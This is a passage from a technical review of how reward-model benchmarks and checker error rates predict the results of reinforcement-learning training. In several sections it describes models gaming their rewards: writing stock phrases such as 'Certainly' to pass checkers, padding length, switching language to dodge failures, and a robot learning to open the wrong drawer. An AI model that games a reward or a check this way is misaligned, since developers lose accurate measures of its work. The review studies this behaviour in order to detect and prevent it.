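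Switching to another benchmark would not have helped. Across these 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench and three other tests correlate with each other at 0.89 to 0.98, so selecting by any of them would have led to nearly the same choice of reward models.

For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate version of the trained model over a range of settings, which may have hidden differences between the reward models. If a reward model improved the assistant for a while and then ruined it, the figure shows only the improvement. A developer without trusted final scores wouldn't know when to stop training. Reporting the best version could explain part of the plateau between 49.8 and 68.5.

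### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but training also uses the distances between them. Suppose a model gives a good answer half the time and a poor one half the time. One reward model scores them 0.8 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both are 100% accurate. The push that training gives towards the good answer is proportional to

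p(1 − p) × (difference in score),

where p is the current share of good answers. That is 0.15 for the first reward model and 0.0025 for the other, which makes training start 60 times more slowly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a theorem. *Reward variance* is the variance of the scores over the answers that the model currently gives to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

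(reward variance)^(−1/3),

whether one measures the reward model's own score or the true reward. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. Perfect accuracy doesn't help, because it depends only on order.

Multiplying every score by 60 would fix the example, so the researchers put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, a reward model has low variance when its scores differ mainly between answers that the model in training rarely gives. For example, it might score gibberish far below sensible answers but give all sensible answers nearly the same score. Reward variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the model in training, and Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model for one starting model can train another very slowly.

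For the main experiment, the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of answers from Pythia and other models. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
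|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% of training prompts with Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. Gold reward rose more slowly when training used the squeezed gold model than when it used less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy raised gold reward more than training on the gold model itself. With longer training, gold reward under a proxy levelled off sooner and could fall. An accurate reward model with low reward variance is therefore a poor choice for a short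 training run but a safer one for a long run.

These correlations rest on six reward models, one of which, the squeezed model, is artificial. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers rank the five ordinary proxies in the same order, so only the squeezed model separates the two explanations. The proxies do show that the source of the test answers matters. Accuracy on other models' answers mostly rises down the table as accuracy on Pythia's own answers falls, and a tester who relied on other models' answers would have chosen a poor reward model for training. This may also partly explain why lineage mattered for Malik and colleagues, whose benchmark uses answers from 20 models.

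*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) extends the theory by weighting each ranking error by the harm it does to training, since some errors are harmless or even useful. Across three families of language models, this weighted accuracy usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some judges used as reward models write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The model's quality kept improving with Qwen3-14B and deteriorated with RRM-32B, although the reward rose steadily in both runs.

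The judges' written reasons suggested a possible explanation. In one invented example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but cites its bullet points as the reason. A model trained by such a judge may learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each benchmark item and then decide whether the judge's reasons matched them. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B's reasons did not match in 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

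They then defined a fidelity score, the share of all items on which both the verdict and the reasons are right:

fidelity = label accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons).

For RRM-32B this is 0.747 × 0.41, or 30.6%. Across the evaluators used for training, the quality of the trained models had a correlation of 0.366 with label accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.947 with fidelity.

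The contrast between label accuracy and fidelity depends heavily on RRM-32B, a reward model with ordinary accuracy and bad reasons. The published correlations with the results, 0.366 for label accuracy and 0.947 for fidelity, fit a set of seven evaluators. Without RRM-32B, they are 0.81 and 0.90, so fidelity still predicts the results better, but most of the gap disappears. Two of the seven also came from the researchers' own method, which trains a judge directly for matching reasons. Another comparison counts against fidelity as a predictor, because training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the model trained with it did slightly better (59.4 against 59.1).

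The measurement also favors judges that reason as Gemini does, and Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of wrong reasons of all the models tested. Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's matching decisions against human annotators. But for two of the three benchmarks, Gemini wrote the reference reasons after seeing the stored label. If that label is wrong, the reference reasons support the wrong answer, and a judge that reaches the right answer is marked wrong on both its answer and its reasons.

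The final results also relied on judges. With the best reward model in the study, the trained model's average score over eight tests rose from 53.9 to 61.7. All of the gain came from WildBench, Arena-Hard and MultiChallenge, where a language model grades open-ended answers. On the other five tests, which cover mathematics, science, code and exact instructions, scores fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The correlation of 0.947 therefore largely reflects how closely one judge's ratings of reasons track other judges' ratings of answers.

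*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar failure with ordinary reward models. A higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to better results on Arena-Hard, and how easily the reward model could be exploited mattered more. In training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, rewards rose because answers got longer, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

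### How little six or nine evaluators can show

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify the answer a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 pairs has one answer that meets the user's personal criteria and one that avoids them. On those criteria, human raters gave the first kind of answer an average of about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5, but both kinds scored above 4 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The best evaluator, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject.

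Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select from 16 answers or to train a very small language model. Their benchmark's rank correlation with the results was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks. They conclude that their benchmark predicts results reliably, but with only six reward models, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance. They also report narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on about 1,000 pairs per subject. These intervals show that the benchmark scores are precise, but not whether the correlation would hold for other reward models.

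*PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The published p-values (0.036 and 0.067) imply a sample of nine reward models. With so few models, the difference between 0.70 and 0.63 could come from a few of them moving a place or two in the ranking.

The table gives approximate 95% intervals for these and the earlier correlations, calculated with the standard formula for two normally distributed variables. The approximation is rougher for rank correlations. The intervals are also too narrow where several reward models share a base model or training data, because the formula assumes unrelated evaluators.

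| Test score | Result it should predict | Evaluators | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16, seven tests | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | Human votes after DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| PRMB | Best-of-N, counselling | 9 | 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N, counselling | 9 | 0.63 | −0.05 to 0.91 |
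| Fidelity on HelpSteer3 | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Label accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Estimating a correlation of 0.8 to within about 0.1 takes around 50 evaluators. That is practical for best-of-N, where all the evaluators can score the same pool of answers. Training experiments need a separate run for each evaluator, so 50 evaluators would take a very large amount of compute. This helps explain why the only narrow interval in the table comes from a selection experiment.

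The choice of final task matters too. PRMB scores the selected reply by how closely its wording matches a reference counsellor's, but a good reply can be worded differently. Ma and colleagues used a judge, Qwen2.5-32B, and gave it the user's criteria. It agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but the researchers had built those pairs to differ sharply. Sixteen answers from one small model will usually differ much less, and the agreement figure doesn't show how well the judge can tell them apart.

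Errors in the final scores can raise or lower their correlation with benchmark scores. Random errors lower it by an amount given by the attenuation formula, while biases shared by the benchmark and the final judge raise it. If both favour long answers, a reward model that favours them will do well on the benchmark and appear to train good models.

### A high average that hides a growing failure

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that an average score can hide even when the final measurement is sound. Their reward models score camera images of a robot. In one task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opens the upper one, which is like the medical assistant filing a good referral for the wrong patient.

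They measured the reward model Robometer by its AUROC, the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. A value of 0.5 means guessing. Robometer scored 0.850 over all attempts, but only 0.539 when the failures were wrong-drawer openings. The overall figure is a weighted average:

0.850 = 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914.

Only 17% of the untrained robot's failures involved the wrong drawer. In the other 83%, the robot made little progress of any kind, and Robometer easily distinguished those attempts from successes.

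Luo and colleagues then trained the robot's control program in simulation with several rewards. The simulator records the position of every drawer, so the final labels don't depend on a judge.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
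| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

A developer who checked Robometer's overall accuracy and then watched the success rate rise would have seen nothing wrong. The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Over 120 trials, the program trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

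The formula for optimisation with a penalty for drift explains why successes and wrong-drawer attempts both became more common. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over everything it can replace. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 for all attempts. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both, and wrong-drawer attempts didn't have to score higher than successes to increase. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most, and in one set of runs wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and success fell.

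This suggests a check before training. The tester runs the untrained model, labels each attempt by type of outcome, and compares the average score of each type. The check takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while a single training run takes 5,040 attempts. It was right in all nine of the researchers' studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction in advance. In a block-stacking task, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised the share of wrong blocks stacked from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

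But the tester has to think of the failure beforehand and know which attempts to compare it with. In the stacking task, the robot chose a block by its position, so the right comparison was with correct stacks, not all attempts. The check also can't detect a type of failure that never occurs before training.

The last row of the table shows a repair that needs no labels. The researchers put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place in the simulator, made new images, and had Robometer score them. Opening the wrong drawer then earned almost nothing.

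### A judge's reward beside the answer key

Instead of correlating many evaluators, a researcher can compare one with the best and worst possible rewards. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, did this for a judge built by their own company. The judge has about 26 billion parameters and estimates the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the answer key. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then used it to train Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, on 5,584 mathematics problems. Only the reward differed between runs. The table shows accuracy on 500 separate problems, graded with the key.

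| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge built on the same language model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is a control, included because other researchers found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the reward carries no information. Training with the random reward made almost no difference here, so the gain came from the judge's verdicts. Training with the calibrated judge worked as well as training with the answer key, with a 95% interval for the difference of −1.75 to +1.50 points.

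Training with the calibrated judge was not clearly better than training with the ordinary judge. The lead of 1.3 points has an interval from −0.5 to +3.1, there was only one training run per reward, and grading the same trained model twice gave results almost a point apart. On the model's own answers during training, the calibrated judge had about half the calibration error of the ordinary judge (0.074 against 0.141). Much of that advantage had no effect, because training rewarded answers that scored above the average of the eight the model wrote for each problem, and in 57% of these groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong.

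The result probably depends on the gap in ability between judge and student. Dorner and colleagues found that judges save the most labels when they grade much weaker models, which suggests the same. In mathematics, the judge also has a definite fact to estimate, which is missing in many other uses.

Training on 1,758 problems that the small model mostly failed brought accuracy to 74.1% with the judge plus partial credit for the correct early steps of a solution, and to 75.3% with the key. The interval for that difference includes zero, but the judge's scores show a likely cause. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32, compared with a gap of 1 for the key. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts slower learning when a reward separates answers weakly, and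 the model did learn more slowly with the judge. By the end of training, it solved 19.6% of the training problems with the judge and 23.0% with the key.

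## Experiments that train models on wrong outcome labels

Testers need far more trusted labels to validate an evaluator if a small rise in its error rate can ruin a training run than if training tolerates large errors. Researchers test how much error training tolerates by corrupting the pass-or-fail labels that a model trains on, then grading the trained model with correct ones. A *checker* here means whatever decides pass or fail, whether it is a program that compares answers with a key, a test suite or a judge.

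### Why random errors slow learning without reversing it

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let r be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. If the checker's error rates are the same for all good answers and the same for all bad ones, the expected reward is

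(1 − specificity) + J · r,

where J is Youden's J. Subtracting the group's average removes the first term, as in the comparison of two systems' pass rates, and leaves

expected advantage = J · (r − average r in the group).

Random errors therefore multiply the average signal by J, which shrinks it but doesn't change its sign as long as J is above zero. The medical judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, so J is 0.7. In a group where half the answers are good, a good answer gets an average advantage of 0.35 instead of 0.5.

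GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the amount of signal lost depends on how difficult the question is. The medical judge preserves 70% of the signal when half the answers are good, but only about 47% when one in ten is good, because random false passes then add a lot of variance.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole training run. Bad answers disappear if J is positive and dominate if it is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts. With J at 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point. They then trained Qwen 2.5 3B to write Python programs with randomly corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below.

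The theory also predicts that models trained on noisy labels eventually become as accurate as those trained on clean labels, but only with unlimited training steps and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Rad and colleagues' noisy runs at J = 0.3 fell short of the 20.8% accuracy reached with clean labels. Accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false failures and 14.6% when most were false passes.

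More training steps cannot close the gap between noisy and clean labels when training includes a penalty. By the formula for optimisation with a penalty of weight λ, training multiplies the odds of a good answer by e^(J/λ). If λ is 0.2 and 20% of answers are initially good, clean labels (J = 1) raise that share to 97%, but labels with a J of 0.5 raise it to only 75%.

A J above zero does not protect every model from collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value.

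### Good enough or destructive

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that training tolerates wrong labels well, but Zhu and Kang (2026) found the opposite in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

| | Plesner and colleagues | Zhu and Kang, mathematics | Zhu and Kang, database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Short Python programs (MBPP) | Competition-style problems | Turning questions into SQL queries |
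| Models | Mainly Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five models, 32 to 685 billion parameters |
| Corruption | Random flips of all test results for a group of answers | Answer keys replaced with the model's own wrong answers | Human mistakes in the stored queries |
| Same error every time? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Share corrupted | 5% to 50% | 10% to 100% | 62% |
| Loss in points | Under 1 up to 20%, 2.0 at 30%, large from 40% | 1.5 at 10%, 9.8 at 100% | 5.7 to 12.1 |

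The losses that Plesner and colleagues report are for Qwen3 8B, measured as the average share of unit tests passed. They used only 90 validation problems, and the 95% interval for the change at 20% corruption runs from −2.9 to +1.8 points, so a loss of nearly three points is possible.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing results at different corruption rates. At 10% corruption, Qwen3 8B lost about 0.6 points and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.5, a small difference given how different the two tasks are. The term "destructive" mostly describes the results of training with every label wrong.

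The percentages also measure different things. Flipping half of all verdicts gives a J of zero, whereas replacing half of the answer keys leaves the labels for the other half of the questions perfect. On a question with a wrong key, correct answers always fail and incorrect answers pass only if they match the key. If a fifth of the incorrect answers to these questions match, and the questions are otherwise like the rest, overall sensitivity is 0.5, specificity is 0.9 and J is 0.4. Consistent with this, Zhu and Kang's models still learned something with half the keys wrong. Five modified training algorithms did about as well as ordinary GRPO and ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels.

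### Which difference explains the rest

Zhu and Kang attribute earlier optimistic results to some of the "wrong" labels being right. They re-examined a dataset whose answer keys were all supposedly wrong and removed the 16.4% they judged correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the original check had missed an equivalent form. Training on the remaining 12,769 problems led to a final MATH-500 score 9.0 points lower than training on correctly labeled data. An earlier study that used the unfiltered dataset had reported a gap of under five points.

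This explains part of the dispute with that study but not with Plesner and colleagues, who flipped test results on purpose and knew exactly how many they had flipped. Their clean baseline is weak because MBPP has only about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass all three. Those programs earned full reward in the "clean" runs, and the trained models were then graded with the same kind of test, so the experiment could not measure how much those errors harmed the models.

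It also matters little whether the answer key or the checker is wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with correct keys but deliberately faulty checkers. Some of these checkers did almost no harm, while others did far more harm than Zhu and Kang's wrong keys. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that each model solved after training.

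| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common maths notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
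| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

These results are the best evidence that the pattern of errors matters, because the task and models are the same in every row. Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most 3.4 points. Persistent false passes lowered it by at least 16 points, and in the worst case wiped out almost all of it. Persistent false failures did little harm here because the models learned to avoid the notation that triggered them. In a more extreme test, the checker marked every English answer wrong, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

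Gupta and Joshi likewise attribute the disagreement between the two papers to the type of error, since one used random flips and the other used wrong keys that follow the model's own mistakes. They class the wrong keys as errors a model cannot exploit. That seems doubtful, because Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones. The model already tended to give those wrong answers, and training reinforced them. It could not learn a single trick that worked on every question, which may be why it lost about ten points instead of collapsing.

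### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Suppose two medical judges have identical validation figures before training. Both pass every good answer and 5% of bad ones, so both have a J of 0.95. One makes its errors at random. The other passes any answer that names a clinical guideline, which 5% of the assistant's bad answers happen to do. With the random judge, no style of bad answer earns more than 0.05 on average, so training favours good answers. With the other judge, naming a guideline always earns full reward, so training makes this more common until every answer names one and passes. J is then zero, and the reward no longer provides a training signal.

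Later performance depends on whether the habit interferes with the task. Egashira and colleagues' models could begin with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly, so they stopped improving but kept what they had learned. Including "python" did interfere, because the models wrote code and then made up its output.

To measure this, the researchers calculated each trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it. A positive value means those outputs are, on average, better than the model's other answers to the same question. They then trained separate models with checkers that passed any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. These are four of the results.

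| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

About 80% of outputs were wrong at the start, so J was above 0.8 for all four checkers. Training with one of them still ruined the model's performance, while a random checker with a J of only 0.5 lowered it by three to six points. The phrase "Let me verify" was harmless because it was fairly rare and tended to appear with worse answers, so the model stopped using it before learning to exploit it.

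Training can go worse with a checker that has a lower error rate. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct value, above or below. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range by accepting errors on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it went worse, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

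Persistent false passes are not always dangerous. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, rewarding it with either the original tests or a larger set of about 105 tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks graded with the larger set, the two trained models differed by only 0.20 points, and the upper confidence limit for the loss in performance from training on the original tests was 0.75 points.

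This is probably because each of these errors is specific to one task. A wrong program that passes the tests for sorting a list gets no reward on a task about dates, so the model has no general habit to learn. Wrong programs made up about the same share of rewarded answers throughout the 400 steps. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might learn to exploit more of these errors.

The stricter labels also need checking. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and could verify only 48% as wrong. A tester who took the larger set as the truth would have substantially overcounted the wrong programs that the original tests had passed.

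Errors from real judges can be closer to the harmful kind. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.704, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 with the real tests. Both judges passed over 90% of the correct programs. The small judge's reward kept rising while the true score fell, as would happen if the model were exploiting the judge's errors, but there was only one training run per judge.

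### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can correct the rewards during training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their *backward correction* applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to each reward:

corrected reward = (reward + specificity − 1) / J.

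For the medical judge, a pass becomes 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.29, so good answers average exactly 1 and bad ones average 0. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies noise, and overestimating the error rates magnifies it further.

The *forward correction* needs only the false failure rate, which is 0.1 for the medical judge. It gives a passed answer a weight of 0.1 and a failed one a weight of −0.9. Good answers then average 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, while bad ones average −0.7, or −J. On average, training makes bad answers less likely and leaves good ones alone, so the average update points in the right direction.

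Both corrections assume that error rates don't depend on an answer's content. Cai and colleagues tested them with a checker that violated this assumption. It rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics tests before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% after training with the backward correction, and 31.9% with the forward correction.

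These gains are surprisingly large because J was at least 0.35 in every format, and under Rad and colleagues' theory, uncorrected training should have helped. The corrected runs also fed their values directly into the update, because GRPO's usual normalisation would have cancelled the backward correction. That change may account for some of the improvement. When an ordinary rule-based checker was used and a small judge estimated its false failure rate, the forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected rule.

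Neither formula can correct an error whose direction varies between questions. J is negative on a question with a wrong answer key, but the correction uses the same positive J for every question. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates for their wrong keys, and it did no better than ordinary training. Their models improved when they corrected the labels directly.

### The breakdown a validation report needs

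If the judge's errors are random, a rough estimate of J is enough. With 100 good and 100 bad answers, a tester can estimate the medical judge's J to within about 0.1. A drop in J from 0.7 to 0.6 would slow training by roughly a sixth, which a developer can usually accept. But the same 200 labels could miss a systematic error that ruins the training run.

Watching the reward during training won't reveal the problem either, because the reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose 60% of answers pass and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all answers are correct. If the pass rate rises to 70% but 30% of passes are now wrong, only 49% of all answers are correct. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no monitor can detect this from the training record alone, because a checker whose passes are all correct and one whose passes include errors can produce the same record.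 Detecting it requires checking a sample of passed answers by a more reliable method.

Experiments should report results separately by recurring features of the answers, such as format, opening phrase, length and type of question, because results can differ greatly between these groups. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), a checker that ignored differences in spacing and notation agreed with human labels on 89.5% of 5,556 mathematical answers. Agreement was 96.8% for answers with square roots but 60.3% for answers with units.

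Xin also found that errors cluster, with a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers to the same question, though some of this may only reflect difficult questions. Clustering is not necessarily harmful. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with 10% corruption, flipping a whole group's results did less harm than flipping the results of single answers, because it either preserved or reversed all the comparisons within the group. Researchers should therefore report what the errors have in common as well as how strongly they cluster.

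For each feature, a developer needs to know:

- how often it appears in the outputs of the model about to be trained;
- the checker's false pass and false failure rates on answers with that feature, as separate figures;
- whether answers with the feature are truly better or worse than the model's other answers to the same questions;
- whether the feature can spread to other questions, as a stock phrase can and a wrong program for one task cannot.

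Testers should devote the most labels to false passes, particularly those with features that can spread. A random sample would contain few answers in a rare style, so testers should sample extra answers from each suspicious style. Zhang's audit suggests that checking for false passes can work before training starts. He sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of false passes later rewarded on each task.

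Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. But when Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted approximate answers, the false pass rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, so a check at the end of a 500-step run would have come too late to save the run.
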